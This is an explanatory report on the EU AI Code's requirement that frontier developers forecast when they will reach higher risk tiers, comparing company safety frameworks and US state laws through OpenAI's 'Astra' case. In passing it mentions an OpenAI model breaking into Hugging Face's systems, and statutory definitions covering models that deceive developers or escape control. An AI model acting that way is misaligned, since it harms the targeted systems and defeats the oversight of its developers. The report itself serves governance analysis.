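# Requirements that AI developers report when they expect to reach higher risk tiers

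## Risk tiers, safety frameworks and the reason to ask for dates

Companies that build the most capable AI models sort those models into risk tiers. A risk tier is a defined level of capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help, at which the developer must have stated safeguards in place. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code") requires developers that sign its safety and security chapter to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier their models have reached so far. The first tier above that one is the developer's next tier. A timing estimate is the developer's statement of when it expects to reach its next tier, given as a date, a range or a probability distribution.

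A regulator with a good timing estimate can prepare for a dangerous capability before anyone has built it. But a developer might meet the wording of the EU rule with a vague estimate that gives the regulator no useful information. It is worth finding out whether the rule mostly produces good estimates or vague ones.

### Cyber attack in OpenAI's tiers

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, describe tiers as categories of expected harm, each with responses fixed in advance so that a company commits itself before it has a finished model it wants to sell. They would prefer numerical tiers, as in aviation and nuclear safety. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, but a 5% chance might not be. They think numerical tiers suit cyber attacks better than most AI risks, because the field already has incident reporting and small harms will probably show up before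 large ones. In practice, developers mostly define tiers by what a model can do, which is easier to test than the harm that would follow.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two risk tiers for cyber attack, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, either by running whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a goal.

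OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out its tiers, tests, safeguards and decision rules. For a High cyber model, OpenAI commits to security controls that meet a stated standard, to protections against misuse before outsiders get access, and to protections against misbehavior by the model itself before the company uses it internally at large scale. For a Critical model, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. As of April 2025, it had defined the Critical tier but had not yet written the standard that safeguards for that tier would have to meet.

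OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian law and published in May 2026, gives more detail on how the company decides that a model has crossed into a tier. OpenAI starts with automated tests. Some of them can rule out a crossing, but none can establish one alone, so OpenAI adds evidence such as expert attempts to misuse the model and then makes a "holistic judgment". When it could not rule out a crossing, it has treated the model as having crossed. The tiers in this framework are numbered, not named. Tier 3 for cyber attack repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, and Tier 2 is close to High.

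OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it was still using the old labels in November. It rated both of its newest models Critical for cybersecurity in that month's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, on September 1, 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Critical corresponds to Tier 3, and the May document has no Tier 4. Unless the fuller version that goes to the EU regulator defines one, OpenAI has no higher tier for cyber attack to estimate a date for.

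### The same words for different things

Other developers use other names. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found twelve published safety frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them have capability thresholds. The table's Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon rows come from that survey and give the names in force in December 2025. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind rows are from 2026.

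| Developer | Names for tiers | Framework and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | Preparedness Framework, version 2; in use November 2026 |
| OpenAI, for EU and Californian law | Tier 1, Tier 2, Tier 3 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level, Critical Capability Level | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Capability Thresholds, such as CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2; December 2025 |
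| Microsoft | Low, Medium, High, Critical | Frontier Governance Framework; December 2025 |
| Meta | Moderate, High, Critical | Frontier AI Framework; December 2025 |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Frontier Model Safety Framework; December 2025 |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

Developers can use the same tier names for different levels of capability. OpenAI rates a model High if it enables novices with some basic technical training to create known biological or chemical threats. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to build and use a known weapon of this kind. Two developers that both give a date for "Critical" may therefore be predicting quite different events, which makes their answers hard to compare or combine.

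Google DeepMind added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, on April 17, 2026, according to a post it has since updated (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches this level gets proportionate assessment and safeguards before it reaches a Critical Capability Level.

### Why a voluntary code carries legal weight

Most of these frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the EU's AI Act is binding law, and it has special rules for what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, systemic risk comes with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that have a significant impact on the EU market. Since that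 is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A single chip doing a million billion operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Office of any model with systemic risk that will go on the EU market. The Office also appointed the thirteen independent experts who drafted the Code in a process with more than 1,400 participants.

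Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission says the Code creates no obligations of its own. The obligations come from the Act, which describes only in general terms how developers should assess and reduce systemic risk. The Code gives them a detailed way to show that they have done so. Developers that sign and rely on it (signatories) get a simpler process, because the AI Office focuses on whether they follow the Code. Those that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office by other means that they do.

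So a signatory that leaves out its timing estimate weakens its evidence that it obeys the law, which can lead to fines, though it does not break a freestanding legal duty to forecast. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, about four months ago. From the same date it can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out. Before that, the AI Office had promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

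### The argument for asking

The case for asking developers for dates rests on three premises. Safeguards and public preparations take time to build, a test can show that a model has crossed into a tier only after the fact, and a company knows its own plans better than anyone outside it. If all three are true, a regulator that waits for test results will find out too late, and should ask the developer beforehand. Astra is a good test of the argument because OpenAI documented the crossing almost week by week.

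One reason to ask for dates is that safeguards take time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes what a possibly Critical model required: stronger isolation for any code the model writes, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays". It had paused part of its training for two weeks, and a significant number of workloads were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new standard.

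OpenAI gave its first public warning on August 7 and announced Astra's release four weeks later, on September 3, in its *Safety overview* (2026). Regulators would still have reason to ask for a forecast, even if four weeks were enough for OpenAI. The company had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High, and it was already rebuilding its research environment after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was also judging its own readiness, not anyone else's. Hospitals, banks and the people who maintain old software had the same four weeks, most of them without access to the model, and a warning in the spring would have been much more useful to them.

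The evidence supports the claim about tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, dated July 9, 2026, rates the company's best released models High for cybersecurity and places no model at Critical. Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that evaluations from the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical for a model it was already using internally. This matters because the Critical tier calls for safeguards during development, not only at release.

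Developers can reduce the problem by setting lower warning thresholds. OpenAI does this by treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that a model has reached it, and Google DeepMind does it with its tracked levels. Crossing a lower threshold shows that a model is closer to the dangerous tier than the last one was, but not whether that tier is a month or two years away, which is most of what anyone deciding what to build first needs to know. Caputo and colleagues want developers to sort models into tiers before training starts, based on estimated capabilities, which is already a forecast but doesn't include a date.

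A developer knows how much computing power it has on order, which training runs it has scheduled and how its half-finished models score, while outsiders see mostly what it releases. When OpenAI slowed Astra down, the US government learned of the plan because the company "voluntarily informed" it, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But a developer can know its plans without knowing what they will produce. The August 7 post reads as if the result was new to OpenAI too. This is the weakest of the three steps, since it supports asking the developer first but leaves open how good the answer will be.

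A developer's estimate can be useful without being very precise. A regulator deciding whether to hire cyber specialists this year needs to tell "probably within six months" from "probably not before 2029", but it doesn't need to know the exact month.

### What a timing estimate is not

People easily mistake a test result for a timing estimate, especially when scores climb fast. For example, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into practice systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI added that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The warning was useful, and the first High model did follow in February, but the warning included no date or probability, and the scores were for models that already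 existed. Estimating timing from such scores requires deciding which score corresponds to the tier and predicting how fast scores will keep rising, and both steps can go wrong.

The Code asks developers to estimate when they will have a model at the next tier, not when they will release it. They may have the model months before customers do, and may never release it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that on September 1 OpenAI confirmed Astra had reached Critical but declined to say when it would come out. A company can therefore keep its launch dates private for commercial reasons and still give a regulator a timing estimate, although a precise estimate may reveal something about the launch.

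A timing estimate differs from a forecast of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A timing estimate covers one risk and one defined tier, while an AGI forecast gives a single date for everything at once, and AGI has no agreed test. In November 2026, according to ratings quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI would therefore still need to estimate when its models will reach Critical for each of the other two risks, and those dates could be years apart. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away, or that the term is meaningless, can still sensibly estimate when a model will be able to help an expert design a new pathogen.

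## What the EU Code of Practice requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) lists what a signatory's safety framework must contain. One sub-point, Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), requires the developer to estimate when it expects to reach higher risk tiers. The items just before it cover the developer's risk tiers and the safeguards it would need at each one. A framework that follows the list therefore shows readers which safeguards the developer would have to build for its next tier and roughly how long it has to build them.

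For each systemic risk that has tiers, the developer must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its models, and must justify the estimate. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution and may draw on forecasts made with other developers.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

Developers must estimate when they expect to reach a higher risk tier for "each systemic risk", which means at least four estimates per developer. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess using tiers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, but if tiers don't suit one of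 those, they may judge it by other criteria and don't have to give an estimate for it. Because the Code counts CBRN weapons as one risk, a developer could file a single date for all of them, although a model that helps someone grow a virus may be useless for building a nuclear bomb.

The chapter's glossary doesn't define "reasonably foresee". In ordinary legal use, the phrase covers what a careful company would expect given what it knows, which is a stricter standard than what its staff believe. A developer that has scheduled its largest training run for March can't reasonably leave that run out of its forecast. But a missed date is not in itself a breach, because under one of the chapter's recitals (introductory principles), everyone is to understand information about future developments as subject to change.

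"Will have a model" covers models that the developer never releases. It also covers versions with few or no safeguards, because the glossary counts all versions of a model together when it comes to risk. A developer therefore can't use its public version's refusals to help with attacks as evidence that it is still at a lower tier. The phrase doesn't specify when, during training, a developer starts to "have" a model. A developer may also have a dangerous model before it knows the model is dangerous, as happened with OpenAI's possibly Critical model in August 2026. The estimate concerns when the developer first has the model, which is harder to identify, even afterwards, than when it learns of the danger.

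The tier "already reached" is the highest that any of the company's models has reached, released or not. As a result, if a developer estimates when it will reach cyber tier 4, the AI Office can infer that the developer already has a tier 3 model, even if it hasn't released one.

Read very literally, "exceeds" creates two problems. If tier 2 is a minimum score, a model that beats the minimum by one point exceeds tier 2, and the estimate would be worthless. A developer that has not yet reached its lowest tier also has no "highest tier already reached." The drafters asked for every measure to be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Read that way, the measure requires the developer to estimate when it will reach the next tier up, or the first tier if it has reached none. A developer at tier 1 of 4 does not have to give dates for tiers 3 and 4.

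Developers "may" use ranges or probability distributions, so a single date is also allowed. A distribution is the most informative option because it shows how likely the developer thinks it is to reach the tier early. A range is ambiguous unless the developer attaches a probability to it. "2027 to 2031" could mean that the developer is nearly certain it will reach the tier in those years, or that it thinks this is slightly more likely than not.

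Developers may use surveys and estimates "produced with other providers", so they could use a pooled forecast, which combines several developers' separate answers into one estimate. But a developer may only "take into account" such a forecast. It must still estimate when it will have the model, and a forecast for the industry's leader is of little help to a company a year behind.

The duty to justify the estimate is the strictest part. Developers must give at least their assumptions and uncertainties, because under the glossary whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum. The justification matters more than the form of the estimate because a regulator can check an assumption long before the forecast date. If an estimate depends on a new data center opening in June, the AI Office can ask in July whether it has opened.

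### The measures that support the estimate

Measure 4.1 requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, which gives forecasts an event that people can recognize when it happens. Developers may add other elements to the definitions, such as a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) or an estimate of the risk. They must include at least one tier that "the model" has not reached, so that there is always a tier left to forecast.

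Under this rule, to sell Astra in the EU and rely on the Code, OpenAI has to define a risk tier above its highest published one and estimate when it will reach that tier. The new tier need only appear in the version of its framework that it gives the AI Office.

However, Measure 4.1 concerns the model under assessment, while the timing estimate concerns all the developer's models, so a developer can have enough tiers for the first but not the second. Suppose a company keeps a tier 3 model in-house and prepares a tier 2 model for release. Three tiers are enough under Measure 4.1 for the tier 2 model, because it has not reached tier 3. But the company has no tier above 3 for which to estimate a date.

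Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor their models after release and to use "best efforts" to gather information that helps with the timing estimates. Its examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, public leaderboards, and watching known malware and online forums for signs of how people use a model. Monitoring can reveal that a released model is more capable than the developer's tests suggested, which would mean the next tier is closer than expected. But most of the evidence about a future model is in training plans and tests of unreleased versions. Measure 3.1 fills part of this gap by listing forecasts of computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency among the ways to gather background information on a risk.

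To keep the estimate current, Measure 1.3 requires developers to assess their framework at least every 12 months, counted from the release of a model. They must do so sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model has gained, or is likely to gain, materially different capabilities. The assessment must consider how the developer expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months. Developers must then update the framework "without undue delay", add a changelog explaining what changed and why, and give the AI Office each new version within five business days.

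An estimate can also affect what a developer is allowed to do, though only if the date is near. Measure 4.2 requires a developer to act before going further with a model if its risks are unacceptable or foreseeably soon will be. If a company expects the model it is now training to reach the next tier in three months and has no safeguards ready for that tier, its estimate is in effect a written reason to stop and build them.

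Developers must also look ahead in a second document, the Model Report, which covers one model and goes to the AI Office by the time that model reaches the EU market. Measure 7.3(4) requires the developer to describe in general terms the techniques and resources it will use to improve the model over the next six months, how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and any new safeguards it plans. The horizon is fixed here, but the developer doesn't have to name a tier or give a probability. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a better model within a month.

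The AI Office can check a developer's framework against its Model Report. If the report describes a new training method that should make the next model much better at finding software flaws, but the developer says in the framework that it expects to reach the next cyber tier in 2030, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

### A worked example

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, has three tiers for cyber attack. A tier 1 model helps skilled attackers work faster. A tier 2 model can break into a small company's network by itself, and a tier 3 model can do the same to a large, well-defended company. Larkfield measures tier 3 with 40 practice networks built to resemble those of large companies, and counts a model as tier 3 if it takes over at least 24 of them without help. Its best model is at tier 2. In January 2027 Larkfield writes:

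> The highest tier that any of our models has reached for cyber attack is tier 2. We estimate a 10% chance of having a tier 3 model by July 2027, 50% by July 2028 and 90% by the end of 2030. Our best models took over 4 practice networks in January 2026, 8 in July and 12 this month. If that trend continues, they will take over 24 in July 2028. We assume that our new data center opens this fall and that the practice networks are about as hard as real ones. Our main uncertainty is whether a new training method will speed up progress.

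METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) has a separate place for estimates of when a developer expects to reach higher risk tiers.

In December 2027, a new Larkfield model takes over 27 of the 40 networks, crossing the threshold seven months before the middle date in Larkfield's forecast. Larkfield had put the chance of a crossing by December 2027 somewhere between 10% and 50%, so its forecast was late but not unreasonable.

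Larkfield has to decide whether the risk is acceptable with its existing safeguards, and may not go on with the model until it is. The jump in capability is also a reason to reassess the framework immediately. The model has reached Larkfield's highest cyber tier, so Larkfield must add a fourth before it can sell the model in the EU, perhaps for models that invent new kinds of attack on the best-defended targets. It also needs a new test, because even a perfect score on the old one would only show that a model is very capable for tier 3. A single result on the new test can't show a trend, so Larkfield's estimate of when it will reach tier 4 will probably be less accurate than its estimate for tier 3 was, although a mistake about tier 4 would matter more.

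Larkfield must explain in the changelog why it changed the framework, but it doesn't have to mention that it had expected to reach tier 3 in mid-2028.

### How the requirement changed between drafts

The requirement was in all three drafts published before the final text. In the first, which the European Commission released in November 2024, a single sentence required developers to give "best effort" estimates of when they expected to develop a model that triggered their risk indicators, the signs they would use to recognize a dangerous capability or tendency. The draft already had tiers of severity, but the estimates did not refer to them.

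The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) made the requirement much broader. Developers would have to estimate a date for every tier they had not yet reached and describe the milestones they expected on the way, such as changes in a measurable score. The drafters also wanted tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" across developers where possible, which would have made estimates much easier to combine or compare.

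In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* raised the standard for forecasts but reduced what they had to cover. It dropped the milestones and the comparable scale.

| Version | What needs an estimate | Form and method | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Any model that triggers the developer's risk indicators | Best effort | None specific to forecasts |
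| Second draft, December 2024 | Every tier not yet reached | Best effort, with uncertainty; ranges or distributions allowed | Milestones before each tier; a target of estimates for 100% of unreached tiers |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The capabilities behind every tier that depends on them, if no released model has them | Best efforts and state-of-the-art methods; numbers where possible; assumptions, justifications and uncertainties | Refine and validate estimates over time |
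| Final text, July 2025 | The next tier for each risk | Ranges or distributions allowed; assumptions, justifications and uncertainties | Keep the whole framework up to date |

The drafters explained some of these changes in notes in the third draft. They dropped the comparable scale because it contradicted the freedom they were giving developers to define tiers in different ways. They limited forecasts to capabilities because stakeholders had objected that outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, are harder to predict. That objection is a good one, because the damage a model does depends partly on attackers, defenders and luck, and a developer has no special knowledge of those.

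The notes don't identify the stakeholders. The drafters' opening statement, which the European Commission published with the third draft, mentions 336 survey responses on the second draft, workshops for developers, and meetings with EU governments and members of the European Parliament. In the same statement, the drafters announced that they were dropping numerical targets throughout the Code, so the forecasting target was not singled out. The final chapter has no such notes and does not show who asked for the last round of cuts.

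The cuts removed the requirements to forecast every unreached tier, use state-of-the-art forecasting methods and give numbers where possible. Limiting the forecast to the next tier is defensible, because an estimate for a tier three steps away would be mostly guesswork. Such an estimate would still have been useful, since safeguards for the highest tiers may take the longest to develop.

Dropping the duty to validate past estimates is harder to justify. The third draft would have required developers to refine their estimates in later versions of the framework and validate them, for example by comparing them with historical trends. This would have taken little work, because developers would already have had the old estimate and the new test results.

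The final text is stronger than the third draft in two respects. First, the capabilities a developer still has to forecast now depend on all of its models, not only those it has released. Second, the developer must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. The third draft required at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, but it did not require developers to add another after reaching it.

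In a statement published with a readable copy of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters recommended reviewing the text regularly, for example every two years. The first review on that schedule would fall in the summer of 2027 and would be a chance to restore the duty to validate.

### What a developer could get away with

Suppose Larkfield had instead written: "We expect to reach tier 3 between 2027 and 2040. This is our expert judgment. It assumes continued progress in AI, which is highly uncertain." The entry has a range, a justification, an assumption and an uncertainty, but it is pro forma, meaning that it satisfies the wording of the rule but would not change what any reader believes or does.

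The sub-point sets no maximum width for a range and no minimum period that a forecast must cover. Larkfield could also write that it doesn't expect to reach tier 3 within the next three months. That might be true, but it wouldn't help a regulator decide whom to hire this year.

The AI Office would have some grounds to object to Larkfield's thirteen-year range. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the glossary defines the term as going beyond best practice. If other developers give probabilities and explain how they got them, a thirteen-year range with a one-line explanation is hard to defend as state of the art. But Larkfield could reply that the drafters removed the demand for state-of-the-art methods from this requirement. The AI Office would have a stronger case if it objected that Larkfield gives almost no justification for the range, since the text clearly requires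 one.

If a developer writes only that the date is "not foreseeable", the entry should fail. The framework "will contain" an estimate for each risk with tiers, and the text makes no exception for difficult cases. A developer that is very unsure can give a wide distribution, which is presumably why the drafters mention distributions. These reasons outweigh the best argument for accepting the entry, which is that the sub-point covers when developers reasonably foresee a crossing, so a developer that honestly foresees none has nothing to report. An entry that gives a 5% chance within two years, explains why, and declines to go further would be much easier to accept, because it commits the developer to a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

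The Code does not require anyone to track whether developers' estimates of when they will reach higher risk tiers prove accurate. The closest requirement in the final text is Measure 4.1, which says developers must leave a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar risk assessments. That measure concerns how dangerous a model is now, so it covers timing estimates only if read generously. The AI Office can check the estimates itself, since it receives every version of each developer's framework. It will have few to check, because each developer gives one estimate per risk at a time and it may take years to find out whether an estimate was right.

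The most serious weakness is that developers choose the tiers. They must justify their choice, and the tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. But a developer can still set its next tier so far above its current models that a distant date is easy to defend. It can also add a tier just above its current models, which makes the estimate easier to get right but less important.

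Adding a tier often improves safety. For example, Google DeepMind's tracked levels trigger some safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. But if a developer uses both levels as tiers under the Code, then until a model reaches the lower one, the developer doesn't have to estimate a date for the more dangerous one, which is the date that matters most to hospitals and banks. The second draft would have required an estimate for each tier.

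### Who has signed, and what the others must show

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which requires the timing estimates.

Many of these companies will not have to write an estimate, because the chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The drafters assumed that the EU's rules for such models would cover about 5 to 15 developers. If all of them signed, each with four required risks, there would be 20 to 60 timing estimates at any one time, few enough for a small team to read closely.

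Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, according to an update to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek is on the Commission's list of signatories.

Developers of models with systemic risk have four duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, even if they haven't signed the Code. They must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave; assess and reduce possible systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect their models and infrastructure against cyber attack. Those that haven't signed must make their own case that they comply, because they can't rely on the Code as an agreed standard.

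Article 55 does not mention forecasts, so a developer that has not signed the Code could argue that it has assessed "possible" risks by testing its current models and planning safeguards for the next ones, without giving any dates. The AI Office could answer that planning safeguards for a future model requires some idea of when it will arrive. That argument is reasonable, but the Office would have to win it, whereas a signatory has already agreed to provide the estimate.

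## What US state laws require

California and New York do not require AI developers to estimate when they will reach a higher risk tier, and Illinois does not appear to either. These were the first three states to pass comprehensive laws on the most advanced models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models nationwide (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that writes a timing estimate therefore does so for the EU or by choice. But if it publishes the estimate in the US, a state attorney general may be able to sue over it.

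### The three statutes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach ten topics. These include thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security and the company's internal use of its own models, but not the timing of future capabilities. The only date a developer must publish about a model is its release date, which it can publish on release day. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU figure, but only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework.

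New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act covers the same ten topics and does not require developers to report when they expect to reach a higher risk tier.

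Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. METR's summary of the three state laws, updated on July 28, lists no duty for developers to say when they expect to reach a higher risk tier, and the California and New York statutes contain none. The Illinois act probably has no such duty either, because METR points out where the act goes further than California's, and a duty to forecast would have been one of the biggest differences. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, written before the governor signed the bill, also mentions no forecast.

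### The nearest provisions

The state laws require a developer's framework to cover the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so one threshold is enough. A company whose models had already passed its only threshold would have no next tier to forecast, whereas the EU Code requires at least one tier that the model under assessment has not reached.

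California and New York also define catastrophic risk more narrowly than the EU defines systemic risk. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition leaves out harmful manipulation and models that help human hackers who direct the attack themselves. If a state added a forecasting clause, it would cover fewer risks than the EU's unless the state also widened this definition.

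Developers in both states must review their frameworks at least once a year and describe what would make them update a framework sooner. Neither state requires developers to include forecasts among these triggers, but a company could do so, for example by promising a new review whenever it expects to reach its next tier within six months.

The summaries of risk from internal use may be more helpful to a regulator, because a state could learn from them that an unreleased model is close to a tier. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, the state must agree to any other schedule. Illinois developers will send theirs to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety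 and transparency standards* (2026).

But these summaries concern models already in use, not models that a company plans to train, and companies send them only every three months. A company that announced a release four weeks after its first public warning, as OpenAI did with Astra, could send one summary before the warning and the next after the release.

A developer also doesn't have to file an incident report when a model reaches a new tier. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York gives them 72 hours. The definition covers deaths, injuries and other catastrophic harm, as well as models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises the risk. Discovering that a model could break into hospitals is not an incident if it hasn't done so. The state might first learn of this ability from the next quarterly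 summary, or from the report the developer must publish when it releases the model. That report covers only the new model, while the EU's Model Report must also cover the next six months.

New York requires a more detailed framework than California, though the difference in wording is small. A developer in California must describe how it "approaches" each topic, while a developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York could use that wording to object to a vague account of how a company sets its thresholds. It would struggle to use it to demand a date for reaching a higher risk tier, because the timing of future models is not one of the topics.

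Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits. From January 1, 2028, when its framework rules also take effect, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. METR describes this as a procedural audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. If a company promised in its framework to update a timing estimate every year, the auditor would have to check that it had made the updates, but not whether the estimate was any good.

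### How a voluntary estimate could acquire legal force

All three states can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. Whether a fine could apply to a timing estimate depends on the framework's wording. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company with three cyber tiers, publishes its forecast in a framework under California law. "We estimate a 50% chance of having a tier 3 model by July 2028" is a prediction, so Larkfield still complies with its framework if the estimate turns out to be wrong. "We will publish a new estimate every January" is a promise, which Larkfield breaks if it skips a year. "We will start building tier 3 safeguards once we see a 25% chance of reaching tier 3 within a year" is a more demanding promise, because Larkfield's own estimate determines when it has to act.

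A company could also break the law by making a dishonest prediction. California and New York ban developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Both states exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

A statement qualifies for the exemption only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Larkfield reached tier 3 before the middle date in its forecast, but the forecast still qualifies if the company believed it and had reasonable grounds for it. If Larkfield's researchers had already convinced management that tier 3 was likely within months, the company did not publish the forecast in good faith. If management believed the forecast but forgot to include the company's largest planned training run, it acted in good faith but perhaps not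 reasonably. The attorney general would also have to show that the forecast was materially false or misleading, which would be much easier if an internal document contradicted the forecast than if the forecast was merely wrong.

Employees could supply such a document. In California, staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe their company has broken the law. The company may not retaliate.

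It is unclear whether the bans cover forecasts. Both states define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount of computing power, so a company could argue that a model it has not yet trained is not one of "its frontier models". The attorney general could reply that a forecast is also a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general's reading seems better, especially if the company uses the forecast to schedule its safeguards.

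The ban on misleading statements about risk also covers statements a company makes outside its framework. Suppose a company tells the EU's AI Office in confidence that it will probably reach its next tier within six months, then writes in a blog post that the tier is years away. If a state attorney general could obtain the confidential estimate, it would be strong evidence that the blog post was misleading.

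Some companies may use one document for both the EU and California, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework. California's rules on frameworks and false statements apply to any timing estimate in the published version of such a document. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and moving an expected date by several years might well count as material. California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company could redact the date on these grounds, but it would normally have to describe and justify the redaction, and it would have to keep the full text for five years.

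The fines are small for companies of this size. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough for the framework rules to apply. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives the same figures for Illinois. New York's limits were ten times as high before the 2026 amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Members of the public can't sue for these violations. For a large developer, a lawsuit that exposed its internal forecasts would probably be worse than the fine.

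### New York could add a requirement without a new law

The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services and authorizes it to write rules. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The act gives examples, such as having developers send their frameworks to the office, but does not limit the office to these. A requirement that developers estimate when they will reach a higher risk tier would fit this provision. A developer could argue that the office may only "consider" new requirements, not impose them, but under that reading the provision would add almost nothing to the act.

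California has no comparable power. Its Department of Technology must review the law every year, but only to recommend changes to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The legislature would probably have to pass a new law to require timing estimates.

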